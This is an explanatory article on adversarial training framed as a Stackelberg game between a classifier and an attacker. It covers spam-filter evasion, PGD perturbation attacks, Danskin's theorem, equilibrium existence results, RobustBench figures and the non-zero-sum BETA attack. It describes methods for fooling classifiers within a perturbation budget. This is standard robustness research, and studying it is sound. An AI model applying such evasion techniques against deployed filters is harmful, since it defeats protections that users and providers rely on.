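# Adversarial training as a Stackelberg game between model and attacker

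## Classifiers, attackers and games with a first mover

Adversarial training is a way to build a machine-learning model that keeps working when someone picks inputs to make it fail. The builder trains the model on inputs that a simulated attacker has altered. Game theory can describe this as a game between two players, in which the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it and picks the inputs. A game with this order of moves is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

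Spam filtering is the usual example. An email provider trains a filter on last year's mail, which people have labeled as spam or legitimate, and switches it on. Spammers notice that fewer of their messages arrive, and they rewrite them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers padded their messages with words typical of innocent mail, broke up telltale words with stray punctuation, and changed tactics once providers had adjusted their filters.

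Suppose last year's mail held 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and the word "free" appeared in 80 of the spam messages and 5 of the legitimate ones. A filter that blocks every message containing "free" misses 20 spam messages and blocks 5 legitimate ones, for an error rate of 25 in 200, or 12.5%. After the filter goes live, spammers replace "free" with "complimentary" in 70 of those 80 messages. With the legitimate mail unchanged, the same filter now misses 90 spam messages and still blocks 5 legitimate ones, so its error rate rises to 95 in 200, or 47.5%.

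What has failed is an assumption. Machine learning ordinarily supposes that the training data and the data a model meets later are independent draws from one probability distribution, and this is why a low error on a held-out part of last year's mail is evidence of a low error next year. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that the assumption breaks when people generate the later data in response to the model. Dalvi and colleagues write the change as a formula. Let P(x | spam) be the probability of the spam message x before any attack, and let A(x) be the message into which the attacker turns x. The distribution of spam after the attack, Q, is then

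Q(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over all messages x with A(x) = x′.

In the example, the probability that a spam message contains "free" falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The senders' rewriting rule A depends on the filter, because senders facing a filter that blocked the word "winner" would have rewritten different messages. In ordinary concept drift, data changes slowly for reasons unrelated to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues note that learning methods built for drift let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier. If a provider simply retrains on this month's mail, the senders can rewrite their messages again to evade the new filter.

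### What an attacker does to a finished model

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that assigns a label to each input x. The "free" rule is a very small classifier with two labels. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the classifier's output on x is when the true label is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. This loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. Ordinary training searches for the θ that makes the average loss on the training data small.

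An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, often only slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, a spam filter that looks for the word "free" misses a message offering "fr.ee" pills, although any reader would still recognize it as spam.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give the attacker a set S of allowed perturbations, and for images they focus on the rule that no single pixel may change by more than ε. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.50 can end up anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, and the attacker may change every pixel at once. The budget stands in for a requirement that is harder to write down, that the altered input must still serve its purpose. An altered picture should look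 the same to a person, and an altered spam message must still sell the product.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has done the worst the budget permits. For example, a classifier that labels a number "positive" when it is above 0 has 100% ordinary accuracy on two negative inputs, −0.90 and −0.05, and two positive ones, 0.20 and 0.70. If the attacker can shift each input by up to ε = 0.1, it can push −0.05 above 0, and robust accuracy is 75%. With ε = 0.3, it can also push 0.20 below 0, and robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the inputs unchanged.

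In the Stackelberg games discussed here, the defender moves first and the attacker targets a model that is already trained. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call such attacks evasion. They distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process, for instance by inserting or altering training data. A spammer can poison a filter by opening accounts with the provider and marking spam as legitimate mail, so that the next filter trains on wrong labels. In poisoning, the attacker moves first and the defender then trains on whatever data there are. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, make the same distinction and consider only attacks on the deployed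 classifier. Dalvi and colleagues also state that their attacker does not alter the training set.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The defender's strategies are the models it could deploy, and the attacker's are the ways it could alter inputs. When the defender deploys model θ and the attacker uses attack a, the defender's payoff is U(θ, a) and the attacker's is V(θ, a).

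A pure strategy is a single definite choice, and a mixed strategy is a random draw from several choices with set probabilities. Suppose a provider has time to scan only the text or the pictures of each message, and a spammer can hide the sales pitch in either place. If the scan finds the pitch, the defender gains 1 and the attacker loses 1; if it misses, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 1. A defender who always scans text loses every time to an attacker who knows it. A defender who tosses a fair coin for each message catches half of them on average, for an average payoff of 0, wherever the pitch is. This works even if the attacker knows the odds, because the attacker can't predict each toss.

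The scanning game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains the other loses, so V = −U. Many contests over filters are not zero-sum. In the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the defender loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run, for each legitimate message it blocks, and the attacker gains nothing from the mistake. The attacker gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change to it. These payoffs do not add up to zero, although Benfield and colleagues list the game as zero-sum.

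A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. It is the usual solution when the players move simultaneously or when neither can observe the other's choice. The scanning game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four combinations one player would do better by switching. In its only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, and Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses it as the smallest game of this kind.

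In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees that commitment and plays a best response. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given how the follower will respond, and the follower's response to it. It can differ from the Nash equilibrium of the same payoffs, as a small game with numbers from Garrido-Merchán shows. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second; the filters and campaigns are only labels for the rows and columns.

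| | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Filter B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Filter A gives the defender a higher payoff than filter B against either campaign. With simultaneous moves, the defender therefore picks A, the attacker's best response is campaign 1, and the defender gets 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If the defender moves first, the attacker responds to A with campaign 1, which gives the defender 2, and to B with campaign 2, which gives the defender 3. The better pure commitment is therefore B. The commitment must be binding, because once the attacker has settled on campaign 2, the defender could get 4 by switching to A, and an attacker who expected the switch would have chosen campaign 1.

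The leader may also commit to a mixed strategy. If the defender uses filter A with probability p, the attacker gets p on average from campaign 1 and 1 − p from campaign 2. Below p = ½ the attacker prefers campaign 2, and the defender gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which rises with p. At exactly ½ the attacker is indifferent, and the defender gets 3.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and 1.5 otherwise. The strong, or optimistic, version of Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the favourable choice, and the weak, or pessimistic, version assumes the unfavourable one. A cautious defender would choose p just below ½. At p = 0.49 the attacker strictly prefers campaign 2 and the defender gets 3.49.

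Terminology for the leader's solution varies. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, also call it a Nash equilibrium. They mean an equilibrium of the sequential game, in which the follower's strategy specifies a reply to each possible move by the leader. In the table, committing to B is an equilibrium in this sense, although the pair of B and campaign 2 is not a Nash equilibrium when the players move simultaneously.

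The idea of a leader comes from economics. In 1934 von Stackelberg described a duopoly in which one firm fixes its output and the other observes it before choosing its own. The first firm works out its rival's reply to every possible output and picks the most profitable output given that reply. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a Classifier and an Adversary. They left the general question of its Nash equilibria open, partly because there are so many strategies. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^(2^n) possible classifiers, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Instead, they fixed an order of play. The defender first deploys a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately and is trained as if no attacker existed. The attacker, assuming the defender is unaware, finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets each spam message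 through, and makes them if they cost less than the delivery is worth. The defender then computes the best filter against those changes. Because the defender is replying to a known attack, it is not yet a Stackelberg leader, which would have to choose a filter before the attacker replies. Brückner and Scheffer gave the defender that role in 2011.

### The leader's problem

A defender who leads cannot treat the attack as given, because the attack depends on the model. Let r(θ) be the attacker's best response to the model θ. The defender's problem is then

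maximise U(θ, r(θ)) over θ, where r(θ) is an attack a that maximises V(θ, a).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints. The defender solves the outer problem and the attacker solves the inner one. When the inner problem has several solutions, the defender also needs an assumption about which one the attacker will choose, either optimistic or pessimistic as above. Benfield and colleagues use the pessimistic assumption, since a spammer has no reason to choose the solution that is best for the defender.

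A toy example from Naveiro and Ríos Insua, reduced here to one dimension, can be solved by hand. The defender picks a number θ, then the attacker picks a number a, with payoffs U = −(7θ + a²) for the defender and V = −3(a − θ)² for the attacker. The solution starts with the attacker, who moves last. The attacker's best reply to any θ is a = θ, so r(θ) = θ. Substituting this into U gives −7θ − θ², which is largest at θ = −3.5, where the defender's payoff is 12.25. The −θ² term comes from the attacker's reply and keeps the best θ finite. A defender who treated a as fixed would miss this term and lower θ without limit.

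In a zero-sum game the two levels fold together. Since V = −U, an attack that maximises V is exactly one that minimises U, and the defender's problem becomes

maximise over θ the minimum over a of U(θ, a).

In a zero-sum game, ties between the attacker's best responses don't matter, because they all leave the defender with the same payoff. If that payoff is the negative of the defender's loss, the defender chooses the model parameters θ to minimise the maximum loss over attacks a, so this form is called min-max. Suppose one filter has an error rate of 10% under a first attack and 50% under a second, and another filter has 30% and 40%. The first filter has the lower average error rate, 30% against 35%, but a min-max defender deploys the second because its worst-case error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for the first.

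For a classifier and an attacker with a perturbation budget, Mądry and colleagues write the problem as

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here (x, y) is an input with its true label, drawn from the original distribution, and δ is the attacker's change to it. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker chooses δ independently for each input, so maximizing the average loss means maximizing the loss on every input. Robust training tries to solve this problem. If the attacker has its own costs and aims, like a spammer who pays for each rewrite, the problem generally requires the full bilevel form, with U and V kept separate.

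## Min-max robust training and why it is a Stackelberg game

Let ρ(θ) be the quantity that Mądry and colleagues minimise, the defender's average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Finding the worst change exactly, which would give the inner maximum, is impractical for a large neural network because the loss varies irregularly with the input and there are too many altered inputs to try. Training therefore alternates between an approximate attack on the current model and a small change to the model.

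### One training step

Training works through the data in small batches. For each input in the batch, a simulated attacker starts at a random point within the budget and climbs from there. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker shifts each pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then brings back any pixel that has left the budget:

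next x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) )

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD) even though the attacker increases the loss, because ascending the loss is the same as descending its negative.

Mądry and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. On a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 255, they set ε to 8 and gave the attacker seven steps of size 2. If a pixel with an original value of 130 has reached 137 and the next step would take it to 139, the projection sets it to 138.

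The defender then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered inputs, averages it over the batch, and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. For the next batch, the attacker computes a new attack on the updated model.

A linear classifier with two features computes the score w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Its margin on an input with label y is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is right, and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). For example, with weights (1, 1), input (1, 0.3) and label +1, the margin is 1.3 and the loss is 0.24. If ε = 0.4, the attacker lowers both features by 0.4 because both weights are positive. The input becomes (0.6, −0.1), which reduces the margin to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47. The gradient with respect to w at this altered input is −0.378 × (0.6, −0.1),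 so a gradient descent step with learning rate 1 changes the weights to (1.23, 0.96).

Ordinary training would have used the unaltered input and arrived at weights of (1.21, 1.06). Both procedures raise the first weight. Ordinary training also raises the second, because the second input value, 0.3, is evidence for the right label. Robust training lowers it, because an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can change 0.3 to −0.1.

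### Danskin's theorem

The update treats the altered input as a constant, even though the attacker's best response changes whenever the model does. In the toy game of Naveiro and Ríos Insua, a defender who ignored the attacker's reply lowered θ without limit. Robust training can treat the input as a constant because of Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization.

Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one input after the change δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over δ in S. The theorem requires S to be compact, which for image perturbations means closed and bounded, and it requires the gradient of g with respect to θ to exist and to vary continuously with θ and δ. If a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

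the gradient of φ at θ = the gradient of g(θ, δ*) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed.

So the defender can find the best attack, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss with respect to the model's parameters, without working out how the attack would change if the model changed slightly.

For example, let g = 2θδ − δ², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. The best attack is δ = θ, so the maximum is φ = θ². At θ = 0.5, the slope of φ is 1. Freezing the attack at δ = 0.5 turns g into θ − 0.25, whose slope is also 1. The slopes agree because the attack already maximizes g, so a small change in δ has almost no effect on it. In the toy game with separate payoffs, the attack maximized the attacker's payoff, but small changes in it still affected the defender's payoff, so the defender had to account for the attacker's reply.

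The agreement is only local. A defender who kept δ at 0.5 and went on minimising θ − 0.25 would decrease θ indefinitely, past the minimum of φ at θ = 0. This is why training computes a new attack at every step.

Neural networks satisfy the theorem's conditions only roughly. Common building blocks have kinks where no gradient exists, but Mądry and colleagues dismiss this problem because training practically never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, whereas the theorem is about the global maximum. To see how much this matters, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients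 don't lead to.

They also draw the corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers φ, even if several changes tie for the maximum. This is correct when the maximiser is unique, but it can fail when there are ties. For example, if g = 1 + θδ with δ between −1 and 1, then φ = 1 + |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, and a step against it to θ = −0.1 raises φ from 1 to 1.1.

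### Why the defender is the leader

In the min-max problem, the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker can choose δ based on θ, while the defender must choose a single θ before any δ. This makes it a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. Swapping the two operations would give a game in which the attacker fixes its altered inputs first and the defender then fits a model to them. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that on a finite data set the defender's loss in the reversed game is never higher than when the defender leads.

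The game's first move is the defender's release of the finished model, even though the attack comes before the model change within each training step. The defender does both in preparation for that release, using the simulated attacker to estimate what a real one would do.

The attacker also responds to each input separately. Gao and colleagues prove that an attack is a best response exactly when it makes the worst allowed change to every input. A large change to one image does not reduce the change allowed to the next.

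Under other rules, the attacker can't treat each input independently. An attacker who had to add the same pattern to every image would need a compromise among them. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) considers an attacker who shifts the whole data distribution, with a limit on the overall shift. In the earlier example, the classifier answers "positive" above 0, and the inputs are −0.90, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.70. With ε = 0.1 per input, the attacker could push only −0.05 across the boundary, and robust accuracy was 75%. If 0.1 is instead the limit on the average change, the attacker can move the four inputs by a total of 0.4. Pushing both −0.05 and 0.20 across takes slightly more than 0.25, so accuracy falls to 50%.

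### A classifier with seventeen features

Leading is an advantage because the best model against an attacker can differ from the best model without one. Suppose the linear classifier now has seventeen features. On inputs labelled +1, the first feature is 1 and the other sixteen are 0.3. On inputs labelled −1, every feature has the opposite sign. The attacker's budget is again ε = 0.4 per feature.

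The attacker's best response has a formula. Lowering the margin as far as possible means moving every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and each such move costs the defender ε times the size of that weight. The attacked margin is therefore

y(w·x) − ε · (the sum of the absolute weights).

Consider two candidate models. One gives all seventeen features a weight of 1, and the other uses the first feature alone.

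| | Clean margin | Loss of margin to the attack | Attacked margin | Clean margin ÷ length of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 on all features | 5.8 | 6.8 | −1.0 | 1.41 |
| Weight 1 on the first only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply the margin by ten without changing any predictions, so a fair comparison divides the margin by the length of w, which is √17 ≈ 4.12 for the first model and 1 for the second. The first model still has the larger margin on clean data. Both models have 100% clean accuracy, so a defender who considered only clean data would deploy the first for its margin. A defender who also worked out the attacker's reply would choose the second, because its robust accuracy is 100% and the first model's is 0%.

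If the defender can choose any weight vector of length 1, the largest clean margin is 1.56, which it gets by making the weights proportional to the features. Under attack, that model's margin falls to 0.08. The largest possible margin under attack is 0.6, which the defender gets by putting all the weight on the first feature. Putting weight on any other feature lowers the margin under attack, because the attacker can change that feature's value from 0.3 to −0.1.

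### When a best commitment exists

A leader's problem may have no solution. Suppose the defender uses only the first feature, with weight c. The attacked loss is then ln(1 + e^(−0.6c)), which is 0.44 at c = 1 and 0.0025 at c = 10. The loss keeps falling toward zero as c grows but never reaches it, so no value of c minimizes the loss.

Gao and colleagues rule this out by requiring every parameter to lie between −E and E, for some fixed E. They also assume that the network has fixed width and depth and that its activation functions are ReLUs (which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero) or similarly well behaved. Inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and the loss must be continuous in the network's outputs. Under these conditions, they prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists and that the defender's strategy in it solves the min-max problem.

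The proof starts from the fact that, for any given model, the allowed changes to an input form a closed and bounded set, so a worst one exists. The worst-case loss varies continuously with the parameters, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. In the example, a limit of E = 10 makes c = 10 the best choice. Liu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their attacker, which acts on the whole distribution, using somewhat weaker continuity conditions and a cap on how fast the loss can grow.

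Gao and colleagues point out that when the players move simultaneously, networks of fixed structure need not have a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. They add that earlier existence proofs let the players randomise over models and attacks or choose from much larger sets of functions. A company that ships one network is playing a pure strategy, so the Stackelberg result fits its situation better. But knowing that a best network exists does not help the company find it, and gradient descent may well stop at a different one.

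Gao and colleagues' second theorem concerns robust accuracy, which counts right answers, whereas ρ(θ) averages a loss. The theorem uses the margin loss, which is the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the true one. If a network's output is 2.0 for the true label and its highest output for a wrong label is 1.5, the margin loss is −0.5, and a negative value means the answer is right. They claim that with this loss the equilibrium network has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same structure.

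The argument is correct about the attacker. If any allowed change produces an error, the change with the highest margin loss does too, so an attacker who maximises the margin loss also maximises the number of errors. But the argument also assumes that the network with the lowest average margin loss makes the fewest errors. This does not follow, because the average can fall when a model gets its easy inputs right by a wider margin.

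A one-feature example shows the gap. Let the score be wx + b, with w and b between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, and let the inputs be 0.2 with label −1, and 0.6 and 0.9 with label +1. With w = 1 and b = −0.4, the attacked margins are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so the model classifies all three inputs correctly under attack, with an average margin loss of −0.2. With w = 1 and b = 1, the attacked margins are −1.3, 1.5 and 1.8. The average loss is then −0.67, the lowest possible, so this is the equilibrium model. Its robust accuracy is only 67%, although 100% was possible. The theorem would hold if the payoff counted errors directly, but an error count provides almost no gradient for training.

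### Robust accuracy since 2017

Mądry and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of the clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step gradient attack. Their robust network classified 98.8% of the clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts.

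CIFAR-10 was harder. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Robust training lowered clean accuracy to 87.3% but raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%. Network size also mattered. The smallest networks for classifying digits gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

Figures like these are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that PGD missed. Since then the field has largely adopted AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it. The CIFAR-10 model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) still ranked first on RobustBench in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

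*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's top score for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for another strong network, Swin-L, on a random sample of 1,000 images. In the table, attackers may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet.

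| Data set and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, top of the leaderboard (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L (Reznik and colleagues) | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The last figure comes from only 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about three points and the two ImageNet results are indistinguishable. The leaderboard's ImageNet entry also calls for some caution because it uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% after a stronger attack, which is below the original model's accuracy. Progress has also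 slowed, at least on the leaderboard, where Bunzel found no model newer than 2024.

### The price in clean accuracy and computation

Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. On ImageNet, the robust models averaged 8.5 percentage points lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks with the same architecture. The top robust model was 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier overall, which reached 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 7.6 points, although many of the ordinary networks only approximately matched the robust models' architectures.

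A change to the seventeen-feature example shows how such a loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose the first feature has the wrong sign on one input in ten, and the budget rises to 0.6. The other sixteen features still identify every clean input, so equal weights give 100% clean accuracy. But the attacker can now turn each 0.3 into −0.3, and every set of weights with 100% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0%. Using the first feature alone gives 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy.

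Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable in practice. Gao and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with the margin loss, then retrained it on unaltered images, letting the parameters change by at most 3%. Clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 40.1%. That network was far from the state of the art, so it is unclear whether the best models could gain as much clean accuracy without becoming less robust.

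Adversarial training also takes more computation, since every step of the simulated attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to learn to sort tiny images into ten classes. The ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues used were trained with only three-step attacks.

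More computation alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times what their best model needed. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models they trained and assume today's training methods and architectures.

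People don't reach 100% on these images either. In a small study of attacked images that had fooled the best model, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some no longer looked like their original class. They estimate that about 10% of all the attacked images have this problem, which would put human accuracy near 90% as well. On those images, a perturbation within the budget has changed the class a person sees, so ρ(θ) penalises a model for agreeing with human observers.

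Robustness within the budget also does not make a model classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. On average, 17 other robust models tested on the same images agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

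## Where training in practice departs from the game

Adversarial training only partly does what a Stackelberg leader would do. The defender updates the model against attacks on its current version and ignores how those attacks would change with the model. The simulated attacker maximises a loss, although errors are what matter, and it stops after a few steps, often before finding the worst allowed change. These shortcuts make training practical, but each can leave the finished model less robust than the best model the defender could have committed to.

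### Taking turns is not leading

Suppose the players take turns. The attacker finds the worst changes against the current model, the defender fully refits the model to the altered data, and the attacker starts again. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse this procedure for a linear classifier. Each feature has mean μ on inputs labelled +1 and −μ on inputs labelled −1, and the features are independent given the label. The defender minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on large weights. As in the seventeen-feature example, the attacker's best response is to shift every feature by ε against the sign of its weight.

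Balcan and colleagues call a feature with mean μ non-robust if |μ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then push the mean to zero or past it. They prove that if the weight on such a feature is positive after one round, it is zero or negative after the next, and if it is negative, it is zero or positive after the next. The weak features of the earlier example, with mean 0.3 and ε = 0.4, show why. The means below are for inputs labelled +1.

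| Round | Current weight | Mean after the attack | Refitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | negative |
| 2 | negative | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | positive |
| 3 | positive | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | negative |

Every refit is a best response to the last attack but does poorly against the next one. Whether the whole model converges depends on how much weight these features carry. Balcan and colleagues consider data with one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak ones whose means are below half of ε. If there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the weights never converge.

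A leader would instead include the attacker's reply in its own objective before choosing. With weight w, the weak feature contributes 0.3w to the clean margin and 0.3w − 0.4|w| to the attacked one. The attacked contribution is −0.1w if w is positive and −0.7|w| if w is negative, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that, in their game, a defender who substitutes the attacker's formula into the loss and minimises the result gives every non-robust feature zero weight.

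They also show that the game has a Nash equilibrium, that all its equilibria contain the same model, and that this model ignores the non-robust features. In the equilibrium they give, the attacker shifts the weak feature's mean by only 0.3, exactly to zero, although it could shift it by 0.4. The smaller shift is no less effective, because the model gives the feature no weight, and it leaves the defender no reason to start using the feature. Players who take turns don't reach this equilibrium, because the attacker always shifts the mean by the full 0.4.

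In a synthetic experiment, one feature matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features had mean 0.01, with ε = 0.02. Taking turns gave a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Substituting the attacker's formula gave about 70% on both, the most the strong feature can provide. In a second experiment, linear classifiers were trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones with ε = 64/255, with five gradient steps on the model in each round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 80% with substitution and 20% without it. At ε = 128/255, both methods ended at 0%.

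Ordinary adversarial training makes only one small update per attack. With one gradient step per round, the two methods reached similar robust accuracy on the digits, but the turn-taking method's accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. This is because, by Danskin's theorem, the first step after each attack is the one a leader would take, while later steps rely on an outdated attack. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the penalty left out, the weight falls by 0.01 per step while it is positive and rises by 0.07 once it is negative, so it ends up hovering between −0.01 and 0.07. A smaller learning rate narrows that range. The non-convergence theorem is therefore mainly a reason not to train for too long on the same attack.

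Small steps do not guarantee convergence either if the attacker also takes only small steps. Suppose the loss is θδ, which the defender lowers through θ and the attacker raises through δ. The only equilibrium is at zero, but simultaneous steps of size 0.1 multiply the distance from it by about 1.005 each time, so the players spiral outwards. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) proves that the players can also fail to converge under the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, a common assumption under which each player's slope can be zero only at a best reply. They do converge if they start close to an equilibrium. Earlier work obtained convergence by making one player adapt much faster than the other. Adversarial training is similar in that the attacker takes several steps for each update of the model, but a deep network's loss can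 have local maxima lower than the global maximum, which the PL condition rules out.

### An attacker that maximises the wrong quantity

An attacker can find the exact maximum of the cross-entropy and still cause no error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, worked here for ten classes. After one allowed change to the input, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The model still answers correctly, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. After another allowed change, the true class gets 0.49 and a single wrong class gets 0.51, so the model answers incorrectly, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

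Cross-entropy is a better objective for the defender than for the attacker. When the model misclassifies an example, it gives the true class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Dividing the total cross-entropy by ln 2 therefore gives an upper bound on the number of errors. The defender limits errors by lowering this bound, but the attacker may raise it without causing any.

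Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives:

minimise over θ the average of cross-entropy(θ, x + δ\*, y), where δ\* maximises M(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S.

Here M is the margin loss that Gao and colleagues used. Maximizing it finds an error whenever one exists. In the example, M, measured in probabilities, is −0.01 for the harmless change and 0.02 for the harmful one. The payoffs no longer sum to zero, and the problem needs the full bilevel form.

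The usual zero-sum version still guarantees some robustness if the attacker reaches the highest cross-entropy, although Robey and colleagues argue that it loses every guarantee. In that case, the cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the worst-case error. An average attacked cross-entropy of 0.069, for instance, would guarantee a robust error of at most 10%. But the bound is loose, counting the harmless change above as 3.2 errors and the harmful one as 1.03. Training then works to lower the loss on inputs that no attacker can turn into errors.

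The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, raising that class's output relative to the true one, and keeps the most damaging result. On CIFAR-10 this means nine searches per image. For testing finished models, BETA is nearly as strong as AutoAttack. On nine strong models from RobustBench, a 30-step BETA attack gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above those from AutoAttack, which ran for longer and restarted several times.

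Training against BETA produced more mixed results. The table gives percentages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, first at the checkpoint that did best on validation data and then at the end of training. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training attack | Clean: best, last | 40-step PGD: best, last | APGD: best, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71, 83.21 | 45.91, 39.45 | 44.36, 42.62 |
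| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37, 85.30 | 45.22, 45.00 | 44.32, 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11, 81.72 | 49.20, 48.70 | 45.27, 45.25 |

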